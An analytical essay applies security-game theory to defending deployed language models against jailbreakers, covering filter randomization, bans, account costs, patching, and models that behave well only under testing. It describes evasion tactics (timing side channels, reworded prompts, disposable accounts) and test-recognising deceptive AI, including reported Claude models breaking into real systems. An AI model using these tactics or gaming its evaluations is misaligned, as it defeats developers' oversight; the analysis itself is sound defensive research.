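An attacker who learns from failed attempts is gathering information about the defense. Stackelberg models leave out this process and assume the attacker already knows the defender's mixed strategy, but not which action the defender has drawn from it that day. People who attack a deployed model usually know less about the defender's probabilities, but they can see more of the actual system by querying it.

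### What the standard model lets the attacker see

Suppose one guard protects two equally valuable targets and tosses a coin each morning to choose between them. An attacker who knows about the coin but not how it landed succeeds half the time, no more often than one who picks at random, but an attacker who sees which way the guard walked succeeds every time. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the general argument that if the attacker saw the day's draw before choosing, the defender's expected payoff would be an average of its payoffs from fixed plans, so it could never beat the best fixed plan. Randomizing therefore helps only against an attacker who has to respond to the probabilities rather than the draw.

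The usual justification for the assumption is an example about patrols. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) describes a defender who has to choose a course of action every day and an attacker who can watch for a long time before acting. Such an attacker learns how often guards visit a target but, as *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) points out, not whether they will be there at a particular hour. Watching does the defender no harm, and the attacker then strikes once, without a practice attempt.

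Xu objects that the Stackelberg solution suits only attackers who observe the defender's strategy before they act. Many attackers do little surveillance, and some measures, such as plainclothes police, are hard to spot even with long surveillance. For malware in computer networks, researchers usually assume that the two sides move simultaneously, so neither sees the other's strategy.

### When observation makes no difference

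A Stackelberg strategy is meant for an attacker who watches the defender, and a Nash strategy is meant for one who doesn't. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes a single target and any part of a feasible patrol is itself feasible. The second condition means, for example, that a guard who can cover three targets on one round can also cover just two of them. When both conditions hold, a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can use a Stackelberg strategy in either case.

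In these games, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the ones that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. An optimal commitment must also minimize it. If a commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum, the defender could put more protection on all the targets the attacker likes best while keeping them slightly more attractive than the rest. The attacker would still strike one of them and would meet more protection there, so the original commitment can't have been optimal. This adjustment relies on the second condition, which lets the defender reduce protection on one target without changing it on the others in the same patrol.

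The Los Angeles airport meets this condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours. In an example from the paper, a single guard can patrol either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants 3 or 4. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the target is guarded and 9 if it isn't, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 or −3. If the guard takes the first patrol half the time, an attacker who watches is indifferent between targets 1 and 2, attacks 1 under the usual tie-breaking rule, and leaves the defender with an average of 9.5. If the attacker isn't watching, the defender can't influence its choice and has no reason to send the guard to targets 3 and 4. The guard then always takes the first patrol, which makes target 1 less attractive than target 2, so the attacker strikes target 2 and the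 defender gets −2.

When there is only one attack, the Stackelberg strategy seems to be a Nash strategy in most games. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games, and that share fell to zero as they allowed more patrols. The share was much higher with two or three simultaneous attacks, even when each guard covered only one target.

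One of their examples shows why the number of attacks matters. A defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker can strike two of them. Target 1 is so sensitive that the defender loses 11 if it is attacked unguarded and still loses 10 if the guard is there. An attack on target 2 or 3 loses the defender 3 without the guard and nothing with the guard. The attacker gains 3 from target 1 and 2 from each of the others when they are unguarded, and a guard reduces each gain by 2.

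If the attacker is watching, the guard should spend two thirds of the time at target 1, which is just enough to make the attacker willing to choose the other two. A guard at target 1 can't deter an attacker who isn't watching and does little good during an attack, so in the Nash equilibrium the guard never goes there. The payoffs in the table follow from the example, assuming that an attacker who can't observe the defense acts as in the Nash equilibrium, striking target 1 and one of the others.

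| Guard's time at targets 1, 2 and 3 | Defender's payoff if the attacker observes | Defender's payoff if not |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 (Stackelberg) | −5 | −12.8 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 (Nash) | −12.5 | −12.5 |

Korzhyk and colleagues model the defender's uncertainty as a larger game, in which the attacker observes the mixed strategy with probability $p_{\text{obs}}$ and otherwise sees nothing, and the defender must commit without knowing which case holds. The solution is the Stackelberg strategy when $p_{\text{obs}}$ is one and a Nash strategy when it is zero. In between, it may be neither, though a strategy that is both remains an equilibrium strategy at every value. They offer this as a starting point for research and don't say how to estimate $p_{\text{obs}}$. In the example, the Stackelberg plan beats the Nash plan once $p_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds about 4 percent, because deterring an attack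 on target 1 prevents such a large loss.

### Attackers who have seen only a sample

An attacker may have watched the defender on only a limited number of days and estimated its strategy from them. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, study an attacker who has seen $k$ independent draws from the defender's strategy and treats their frequencies as the strategy itself. They ask how much a defender loses by planning for an attacker who knows the strategy exactly.

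In zero-sum games, it loses little. With payoffs between −1 and 1, $m$ guards and at most $d$ targets per guard, the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk)}{k}},$$

whatever the total number of targets. A hundred times as many observations shrink this bound almost tenfold. The defender also has a guarantee that holds for any $k$, since a plan made for the fully informed attacker does at least as well, on average, against one with only a sample. Whatever the attacker gets wrong can only help the defender, because the plan already holds the attacker's best choice to its minimum.

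The bound is weak if the guards cover a huge number of targets at once. Blum and colleagues construct games in which planning for full observation loses almost half a point on a two-point scale because it doesn't exploit the attacker's ignorance. For an attacker with ten observations, their construction needs guards who together can cover more than 92,000 targets. No patrol covers that many, but a filter screens far more possible texts, so the loss, though small for patrols, may not be small for a language model.

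The guarantee also disappears when the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) describes a game in which the leader plays its first action with probability $p$. If $p$ is at most one half, the follower's best response gives the leader $p$. Above one half, the follower switches to a response that gives the leader $-p$. If the follower observes $p$ exactly, the leader commits to one half and gets 0.5. A follower who estimates $p$ from a sample will see a frequency above one half about half the time and switch, so the leader's average payoff is about zero. A larger sample doesn't help, because $p$ is exactly at the threshold and the estimate will still be above it about half the time.

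Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this kind of loss persists in any game where the leader has two actions, the optimal commitment is a mixture, and the leader's payoff jumps at that point. They propose moving the commitment slightly away from the boundary, by an amount that depends on the sample size. In this game, a leader who expects the follower to have 100 observations could play the first action 40 percent of the time and get about 0.39. A leader who expects 10,000 observations could play that action 48.5 percent of the time and get about 0.48. In random security games with five targets, these shifted commitments did much better than the standard one even when the attacker had many observations.

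A defender can also gain only a limited amount from an attacker's ignorance. When the attacker has made $N$ observations, no commitment can beat the full-observation payoff by more than order $1/\sqrt{N}$. A defender who plans for a fully informed attacker and adds a small margin therefore does nearly as well as possible against an attacker who has watched for a long time. This guarantee is much weaker when the attacker has made few observations.

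### Attackers who glimpse today's draw

An attacker may also learn something about the draw itself, perhaps by noticing on the way to an attack that one terminal has a checkpoint. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies an attacker who knows the mixed strategy and also sees whether one particular target is protected that day.

The example is a zero-sum game with two guards and four targets. The defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes target 1 or 2 while it is guarded and −2 if it is unguarded. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. Without a leak, the defender should guard each of the first two targets two thirds of the time and each of the others one third of the time, for an expected payoff of zero whichever target the attacker chooses.

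Suppose the defender sends the two guards to targets 1 and 2 on two days out of three and to targets 3 and 4 on the third. An attacker who can see target 1 knows where both guards are. The attacker strikes target 3 or 4 when target 1 has a guard and strikes target 1 when it doesn't, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −4/3. Another schedule guards each target just as often but mixes the pairs, so the attacker learns less about the other targets from seeing a guard at target 1, and the payoff is −8/9. The best plan gives −1/3. It keeps one guard at target 1 every day, so the attacker always sees the same thing, and randomizes only the other guard.

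Once information leaks, the defender therefore has to consider which targets it guards together, as well as the probability of guarding each one. Xu and colleagues write the search for the best plan as a linear program and show that a key subproblem in solving it is NP-hard even for the simplest security games. They tested several methods on payoffs from the Los Angeles airport and on simulated games with 20 targets. A leak from a single target caused large losses. Planning for the leak reduced the loss to about 65 percent of a standard schedule's loss with the airport payoffs, and to about half in the simulated games.

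A deployed model can leak which defense it drew at random in a similar way. Suppose a developer randomly assigns half of all conversations to a strict filter and half to a lenient one, and the strict filter makes replies noticeably slower. An attacker can open each conversation with a harmless question, abandon the slow ones, and send the harmful request only in a fast one. The strict filter then gives no protection against this attacker, although it still covers half of all conversations. As in the best plan of Xu and colleagues, the developer can make the visible feature constant, here by delaying the faster replies so that all replies take the same time.

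### How a query differs from surveillance

An outsider usually learns how a deployed model treats a harmful request by sending it, and if the model answers, the attack has succeeded. Any query sent to study the model may therefore do harm, unlike in the patrol story, where the attacker watches harmlessly for a long time before the one dangerous moment.

The draw also protects less when the attacker can come back and try again on a new draw. In the coin example, an attacker who can try a target every morning without getting caught will succeed within seven mornings more than 99 percent of the time.

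An attacker may even learn something that the defender doesn't know. In a security game, the defender chooses its mixed strategy, so it knows that strategy at least as well as any observer. A developer knows how it trained its model and filters, but it doesn't know every text that gets past them. An attacker that finds such a text by testing the actual system has learned something about the defense that is missing from the developer's description of $x$.

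An attacker with many attempts also resembles one who can strike several targets, which is the case where Korzhyk and colleagues found that observation matters. This resemblance is an interpretation, not one of their results. If each kind of request is a target, an attacker with one attempt has to choose a kind, and a developer can hope to steer it away from the worst, but an attacker with a thousand attempts can try them all. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker in their analysis chooses all its targets at once, while a person querying a deployed model sees each result before the next attempt. That should make the querying attacker stronger, which is another reason to doubt that the reassuring equivalence for a single attack applies here.

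### How much an attacker needs to learn

An attacker who wanted to know the defense as well as the standard model assumes would need a great many queries. If a request gets through with probability $q$ on each attempt and attempts are independent, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ queries is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

With a pass rate of 1 percent, an attacker who makes 10,000 queries would see about 100 successes, give or take 10, so the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.1 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many queries. With a pass rate of 0.01 percent, 10,000 queries would produce one success on average and none at all 37 percent of the time, so the attacker would learn little more than that the rate is low.

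All of that applies to one request in one wording. Equally good estimates for a thousand different kinds of request would take ten million queries, which a developer would almost certainly notice if they came from a few accounts. This might suggest that real attackers know far less than the fully informed attackers in Stackelberg models, and that the models therefore exaggerate the danger.

An attacker who needs only one success can stop long before they have an accurate estimate of the pass rate $q$. The first success takes $1/q$ queries on average, while estimating a small $q$ with a relative error of $r$ takes about $1/(qr^2)$. For a relative error of 10 percent, the estimate takes about a hundred times as many queries as the first success. At a pass rate of 1 percent, the first success takes 100 queries on average and the estimate takes about 10,000.

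An attacker who doesn't know which method works can still succeed without learning much about the defense. Suppose there are 50 ways to disguise a request, and one gets through 5 percent of the time while the others never do. An attacker who tries them in rotation succeeds after about 1,000 queries on average. Testing every disguise enough times to measure the working one's pass rate to within a percentage point would take nearly 24,000. The successful attacker has an answer and one working disguise, but knows little about the rest of the defense. In the Stackelberg model, the attacker needs to know the defender's strategy to pick the best response, but here the attacker only needs a response that works.

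An attacker can do better than rotation by shifting its effort toward whatever looks promising. Ling, Černý and colleagues (2025) study attackers who can change their route through a computer network depending on the defenses they meet. They connect the attacker's best plan to the theory of multi-armed bandits, which covers how to divide attempts among several options while learning how good each one is. They also show that a defense designed for attackers who can't change course may perform arbitrarily worse against those who can.

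Work published in 2026 found that yes-or-no feedback can be enough to defeat strong filters. Even if a developer hides its filters' scores and reasons, each refusal or answer still shows the attacker whether the attempt got through.

### What the replies leave out

An attacker can't learn about some of a developer's protections from the model's replies, even by measuring them perfectly. Staff or software may review conversations hours or days after they end, and the developer may ban an account some time after the request that exposed it. The developer may also have built filters that it hasn't yet switched on, so a method's pass rate may fall from 1 percent this month to zero next month.

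How much delayed reviews and bans help depends on how many answers the attacker needs. If one answer is enough to cause the harm, a review the next day comes too late to prevent it, though it may identify the attacker or reveal the method. A delayed ban is a much greater threat to someone who needs a long series of answers over several months, like the novices in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues.

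Delaying a ban also withholds information from the attacker. If the ban is immediate, the attacker knows which request triggered it, but if it comes a week and 200 requests later, the attacker can only guess. An attacker with many accounts can get around this by sending one kind of request from half of them and another kind from the rest, then seeing which half survives. That takes time and money, so strong attacker types can do it more easily than weak ones.

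Hidden measures have a drawback for the defender, which Conitzer's paper quantifies. A defender can build a reputation only for behavior that attackers can distinguish. If attackers can't tell two actions apart, they will expect whichever one suits the defender better at the time. In one of Conitzer's games, a defender can get a payoff of 6.5 if all actions are visible and 2 if all are hidden. If attackers can tell which of two pairs of actions the defender is using, but not which action within the pair, the defender gets 3.5. A secret review team may catch attackers, but it will not discourage those who don't know it exists. In the earlier example, posting a guard at the sensitive target was worthwhile only because the attacker could see the guard.

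### Attacker types that see different amounts

In the usual Bayesian Stackelberg game, each attacker type has its own goals and actions, but all types see the defender's exact mixed strategy. Attackers of a deployed model differ a great deal in what they see.

Suppose a filter catches 19 of the 20 known ways of disguising a request, and always makes the same decision about the same disguise. Casual attackers, 99.9 percent of the total, pick one disguise at random and try it once. Persistent attackers work through the list until they succeed.

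| | Casual attackers | Persistent attackers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 5% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Predicted if all types observe the defense fully | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Measured with one disguise at random per attacker | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The test with random disguises estimates the average to within a tenth of a percentage point, even though it is off by a factor of twenty for the persistent attackers. A developer who checked the test against real incidents would probably find that it predicted the overall rate very well. The model with full observation is accurate for the persistent attackers but overstates the average by a factor of about twenty, which could lead the developer to refuse many honest users to stop people who would have given up anyway.

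Tests with fixed attacks can be even further off than this, as they were for two of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke.

Overestimating what an attacker knows is safer than underestimating it, but Blum and colleagues' result guarantees that this errs on the side of caution only in zero-sum games. When the attacker's and defender's interests are not exactly opposed, an attacker who knows less may do more damage. In the example with the sensitive target, a defender following the Stackelberg plan loses 5 to an attacker who has seen where the guard goes and 12.8 to one who hasn't.

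## Whether the defender of a deployed model is committed

In a Stackelberg game the defender commits first, which involves three separate conditions. The defender chooses its defense before the attack, randomizes it in a way the attacker can't predict, and doesn't change it afterward. An airport patrol roughly satisfies all three on the day of an attack. Whether the defender of a language model does depends on how the developer offers the model.

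| | In place before the attack | Random in a way the attacker can't predict | Unchanged afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Yes | No, the attacker controls the randomness | Yes |
| Hosted model | Yes, for each query | Yes, but the attacker can ask for a new draw | No |
| Hosted model with account rules | Yes, for each query | Yes, and new draws may use up accounts | No, though the developer can commit to a rule for bans |

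A developer that releases a model's weights is fully committed to that model, because it can't recall or repair the copies. This commitment does little for security, because attackers run the model on their own computers, where they can choose the random numbers, practice without anyone watching, and retrain the model to stop refusing. Nasr and colleagues tested defenses that stayed fixed while the attacker adapted, so their results apply most directly to this case.

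A developer that hosts its model can change the model or its filters at any time, often without telling anyone. It can still commit to a response, such as closing an account after a certain number of violations. In practice, developers keep discretion over how they respond. Anthropic tells users that it may warn them, suspend them or end their access, so an attacker has to infer the rule from the company's actions. Anthropic (2025) reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of that year. But bans also affect honest customers. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals and won about 1,700. Pressure from such customers gives a developer a reason to relax its rule, much as the leader in the four-outcome game has a reason to abandon its mixed strategy once the follower has settled on column d.

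### The price of a failed attempt

Randomizing protects a patrol largely because a failed attack usually ends the attacker's chances. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and each failure puts the attacker out of action with probability $c$. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)c}.$$

With $q$ at 1 percent, an attacker whom the guards always catch after a failure succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the guards catch the attacker after only one failure in ten, the success rate rises to 9 percent. It is 50 percent if they do so after one failure in a hundred, and 91 percent after one in a thousand. If failures have no consequences, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. The defender randomizes in the same way in all of these cases.

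How much an attacker loses by failing also determines whether they attack at all. If success is worth $1,000, someone who would lose the equivalent of $100,000 by getting caught should attack only if the chance of success is above 99 percent, while someone who pays one cent per query should try whenever the chance is above one in 100,000.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard success rate counts a success after one query the same as one that used up the whole query budget. It proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that took more queries. How much less credit they deserve depends on the consequences of a failed query for the attacker, which the developer of a hosted model partly controls.

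### Randomness against an attacker who repeats

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied this problem in image classifiers. Their attacker submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong label. They call the effect the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$ on each try, it gets all of $N$ tries right with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.99$ and 100 tries, that is 37 percent. A deterministic version uses the same random numbers every time, so its answer never changes. Averaged over many images, the two versions do equally well on the first try, but only the randomized one becomes more likely to make at least one mistake as the number of tries grows. The deterministic version can still do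 worse on a particular image, because if it gets the image wrong once, it gets it wrong every time.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The defense was randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped them into votes of various sizes. The deterministic version kept its accuracy however often the attacker tried, while the randomized version lost accuracy at every vote size, including the 100-copy votes that the defense's inventors had used.

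This is an early result, and its attacker only repeats attempts. Lucas and colleagues also tried attackers who know the defense and calculate an image to defeat it. For two of three defenses, fixed noise worked about as well as fresh noise. For the third, accuracy under attack was 88 percent with fresh noise and 67 percent with one fixed pattern, though rotating through three patterns eliminated the difference. Fixing the noise also invalidates the mathematical guarantee of randomized smoothing. Randomness can hinder an attacker who uses the model's replies to improve an input step by step, because it makes those replies less reliable.

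### Sampling in language models

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An automated judge labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At temperature 1, the label changed between seeds for 19.4 percent of requests on average. At temperature 0, where the model is supposed to pick the most likely word every time, it still changed for 7.8 percent.

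For 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs, at least one of the 20 replies was a full answer. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two queries to get a full answer in those cases. The estimate leaves out requests that a model answers once in several hundred tries, because 20 replies would rarely include an answer. It also includes many requests whose harm is debatable. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, perhaps because the models' training left it unclear whether to refuse them.

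Setting the temperature to 0 is not enough to give a developer the deterministic defense of Lucas and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies across all five seeds for 73 percent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18 percent. Larsen suspects that small rounding differences in the graphics processors caused the variation. Some label changes also came from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical replies differently.

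Even perfect determinism would only prevent attackers from succeeding by repeating a failed request exactly, and they can reword a request as often as they like. If one wording in a hundred gets through, trying a hundred different wordings gives about a 63 percent chance of success against a deterministic model, the same as a hundred repeats against a model that answers each query with probability 1 percent. Determinism also means that a wording that works once works every time, for everyone who copies it, while a wording that works 1 percent of the time takes each new user about a hundred queries.

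A developer might instead randomize between models. The title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) makes this sound promising. Suppose a developer trains three such models, each with a different weakness, and sends each query to one of them at random. An attacker who knows one of the weaknesses then gets through on a third of its queries, so a few repeats are enough. The developer would do better to have all three models check each request and answer only if none of them objects, though that uses more computing power and refuses more honest users. Permanently assigning each account to one model also stops an attacker from reaching the other models by repeating a query, as long as new accounts are expensive.

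### What a ban does

Account rules give failed queries a price. Suppose each query succeeds with probability 1 percent and the developer closes an account after five failures. An account then succeeds with probability

$$1-0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%,$$

so the attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. The ban does not change the average number of queries, which is still 100. What it adds is the cost of the accounts, and whether it deters anyone depends on that cost.

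| Cost of one account | Average spent on accounts at 1% success per query | Average spent on accounts at 0.01% success per query |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $6 | $600 |
| $10 | $200 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | $20,000 | $2 million |

The calculation assumes that queries are independent and equally likely to succeed, whichever account sends them. An attacker who learns from failures needs fewer accounts, because they can still use what they learned after an account is banned. If the model never answers a particular request, the attacker will fail however many accounts they use.

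A developer that can link accounts to a person does much better. Suppose each ban gives the developer a 10 percent chance of identifying the attacker and keeping them out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding then falls from near certainty to 34 percent, by the formula for failed attempts with each account counted as one attempt.

The calculation also assumes that the developer recognizes every failure as an attack. If it recognizes only one in ten, the attacker has a 38 percent chance of succeeding with each account before its fifth recognized failure, and so needs between two and three accounts on average. But counting every refusal as an attack would penalize honest users. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so someone who sent it 10,000 innocent queries would get five refusals on average, enough to lose the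 account.

### What accounts cost

Sellers verify fake social media accounts for as little as 8 cents each, according to a Cambridge price index described by Min (2025) in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*. The Jerusalem Post puts the typical price of a throwaway phone number below 30 cents. At 8 cents each, the 20 accounts in the example would cost $1.60. An AI company can ask for more than a phone number, such as a payment card, so its accounts may cost much more. The index also suggests that identity checks matter, since the University of Cambridge attributes high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

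Organizations with money can get accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The companies mostly wanted many ordinary answers, so their success is weak evidence of how jailbreakers would fare. But if a network of that size tried jailbreaks, a limit of five failures per account would still allow it 100,000 attempts, and at a success rate of 0.01 percent, about ten would succeed.

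An attacker who uses many accounts risks being detected. Anthropic traced the campaigns to the three companies through evidence such as IP addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and it caught one campaign while it was still running. In another, it saw accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that switching between accounts costs money and can look suspicious, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts less useful. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) treats the attacker's query budget as depending on both the provider's limits and the attacker's ability to get around them. An individual with 20 accounts is much harder to spot than a network with 20,000, so this kind of detection probably works better against large campaigns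 than against someone who wants one dangerous answer.

### When the defender moves again

A developer can patch a deployed model's defense by retraining the model, adjusting a filter or adding a rule. Unlike a ban, which affects one attacker, a patch changes the defense for everyone. The defense in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) starts with an empty list of safety rules and adds to it based on the jailbreak attempts it observes, without changing the model's weights.

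Once the developer can respond, a one-shot Stackelberg solution no longer applies, because the attacker has to consider that each use of a method may reveal it. If the developer notices 5 percent of uses and repairs the weakness immediately, a method lasts 20 uses on average. An attacker who needs 200 answers then has to find about ten methods or ration the ones it has, while an attacker who needs only one answer doesn't have to worry about repairs.

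Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a conversation as a game in which defender and attacker take turns. The defender commits only to its next reply. The attacker sees that reply and chooses its best follow-up, and both sides know everything that has happened so far. In principle, one could solve the game by finding the best last move and working backward, but there are far too many possible conversations, so Han and Zhu sample them with a search method from robot navigation.

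Their defense stores every prompt that has caused a jailbreak. It also simulates how an attacker might continue from harmless exchanges and stores the continuations that would have worked. It then refuses any new prompt close in meaning to a stored one. They tested it on DeepSeek-V3 against an attacker that concentrates on promising lines of conversation, and averaged the results over five runs.

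| Rounds | Jailbreaks without the defense | Jailbreaks with the defense | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The defense helps a great deal, but its relative benefit shrinks as the attacker gets more rounds. Its simulated attacks also come from the same kind of search that the attacker uses, and another attacker might use a different method. The defense can store a successful jailbreak only because a judge labels each reply, so a developer whose monitoring misses a jailbreak cannot store it.

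In online learning, the defender faces a longer sequence of attackers. In each round, the defender picks a strategy, observes part of the outcome, and adjusts. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the number of attackers, their types and how many targets each one strikes can change from round to round in any pattern, so the defender needs no prior. They measure success by regret, the gap between what the defender got and what the best single fixed strategy would have got over the same rounds. They prove that their method's expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

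Randomization matters here too, for a different reason than in a patrol. A defender that always plays the best strategy against past attackers is predictable, so a suitable sequence of attackers can mislead it repeatedly and make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise to the defender's record of past attacks before computing the next strategy.

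Their guarantee requires a finite list of attacker types with known payoffs, each of which observes the defender's current strategy and responds optimally. The environment must also choose each round's attacker before the defender makes its random choice. Attackers of a deployed model can break that last condition by waiting for an update that suits them. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the campaigns it describes, the attackers moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

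A defender with low regret can also do badly against rare attackers. With one attacker per round, one target per attack, three types and 10,000 rounds, the bound that Chen and colleagues prove allows a total regret of about 980. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so a type that appears in ten of those rounds can add at most 20. The defender could ignore that type and still stay well within the bound. Without a prior, the defender no longer has to guess how common the type is, but the guarantee still adds up losses over all rounds, so ten bad rounds have little effect on the total.

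### Repairs and the attacks that prompt them

Patching can give a hosted model security that a fixed defense lacks. Against a fixed defense, an attacker with any chance of success per attempt will eventually get through, and can then use the method forever. Participants in the retest by Cunningham and colleagues needed an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If a developer patched each jailbreak after a week, and the next were just as hard to find, an attacker would need about 1,400 hours of searching to keep access for a year, instead of 27. That would deter many attackers, especially those who need a long series of answers. Most experiments freeze the defense, so they can't measure this benefit.

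An attacker who needs answers for only one afternoon spends the same 27 hours either way. Patches and bans also address only attacks that someone has noticed, so they do little against a method that its finder keeps secret, as with the one-month response in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues. Han and Zhu point out that updates and further training can accidentally open new loopholes, so a developer that patches often has to keep retesting for weaknesses it had already closed.

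## When the attacker is the AI system itself

Bans and patches deal with people who attack a model from outside, but the model itself may also act against its operator. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release in 2026, it strengthened its protections against both unauthorized actions by the model and abuse by users. A Bayesian game can include a deployed model that pursues an aim its operator would reject as one more attacker type.

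The formula for the average loss doesn't change, but the prior over attacker types works differently. Each human attacker is a separate draw from the prior, while all copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same type. The developer's training also affects which type the model turns out to be. This makes the prior depend on the defense, which the standard game doesn't allow.

### One draw for every copy

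Suppose there are 1,000 deployments, and each has a 0.001 probability of being bad, meaning that the system pursues such an aim. The draws might be independent if 1,000 unrelated developers had each trained their own model. If one developer runs 1,000 copies of the same model, there is only one draw.

| | 1,000 independent draws | 1,000 copies sharing one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad deployments | 1 | 1 |
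| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are bad | practically zero | 0.1% |

If every bad deployment does the same harm, the expected loss is the same whether the draws are independent or shared. With independent draws, one or two systems will probably go wrong while the others keep working. With a shared draw, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1 in 1,000 chance that every copy does, which leaves the operator with no good copy to fall back on.

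The expected losses also differ if bad copies can help each other. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of bad copies, so that ten do a hundred times the harm of one. The expected harm is then about 2 units with independent draws and 1,000 with a shared one. Having one copy check another's work also helps less than an operator might expect, because the probability that both are bad is one in a thousand if they share a draw, compared with one in a million if their draws are independent.

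The prior is hard to estimate from experience because all copies of a model share one draw. If a thousand copies behave well for a year, the developer has still seen only one draw. Even twenty good models in a row would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 14 percent of models being bad. That calculation assumes the developer can tell which models were good and that the next model comes from the same distribution as the last twenty.

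Copies of a model differ in their instructions, tools and inputs, and the model may behave badly only in certain situations. Usually, a few copies might misbehave while the rest do their work, which would look much like independent draws. But if one of those situations reached many copies at once, they could all misbehave together.

### What a developer learns from passed tests

The safety case of Clymer and colleagues assumes that a model behaves the same way in testing as it does after release. To see how much depends on this, let $f_b$ be the chance that a bad system fails a given test and $f_g$ the chance that a good one does. If test results are independent given the type, Bayes' rule gives the odds after $n$ passes and no failures:

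$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid n\text{ passes})}{P(\text{good}\mid n\text{ passes})} \;=\; \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\left(\frac{1-f_b}{1-f_g}\right)^{n}.$$

Passing lowers the odds that a system is bad only if bad systems are more likely to fail than good ones. The table uses a prior of 0.001 and a failure rate of zero for good systems.

| Behavior of the bad system | Failures per test | Probability of a bad system after 1,000 passes |
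|---|---|---|
| Recognizes no tests, fails 1% of them | 1% | about 1 in 23 million |
| Recognizes 90% of tests, fails 1% of the rest | 0.1% | about 1 in 2,700 |
| Recognizes 99% of tests, fails 1% of the rest | 0.01% | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Recognizes and passes every test | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

Testing practically rules out a system that can't recognize tests but provides no evidence about one that always can. The developer would need about 230 passed tests to cut the probability of a system that recognizes no tests to a tenth, and about 23,000 for one that recognizes 99 percent of them.

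A developer who doesn't know how well a bad system would recognize tests has to divide the prior between the possibilities. Suppose half of the 0.001 belongs to systems that fail 1 percent of tests and half to systems that recognize every test. After 1,000 passes, the probability of a bad system is about 0.0005. It stays there no matter how many more tests the model passes, because nearly all of it belongs to systems that behave well only when someone is testing them.

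A perfect test record can count slightly against a model. If a good system fails 0.1 percent of tests by accident, it passes 1,000 in a row only 37 percent of the time. A bad system that recognizes every test and makes no accidental errors passes all 1,000, so a perfect record raises the probability that the model is bad from 0.001 to about 0.0027. This holds only if the bad system is more reliable in tests than the good one, which may be unrealistic.

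Even a system that doesn't try to hide its misbehavior can pass if the tests are too similar. Suppose a system misbehaves in one kind of situation out of a hundred, and the developer's 1,000 tests cover only 20 kinds. The system then has about an 82 percent chance of passing them all. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic (2026) writes that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

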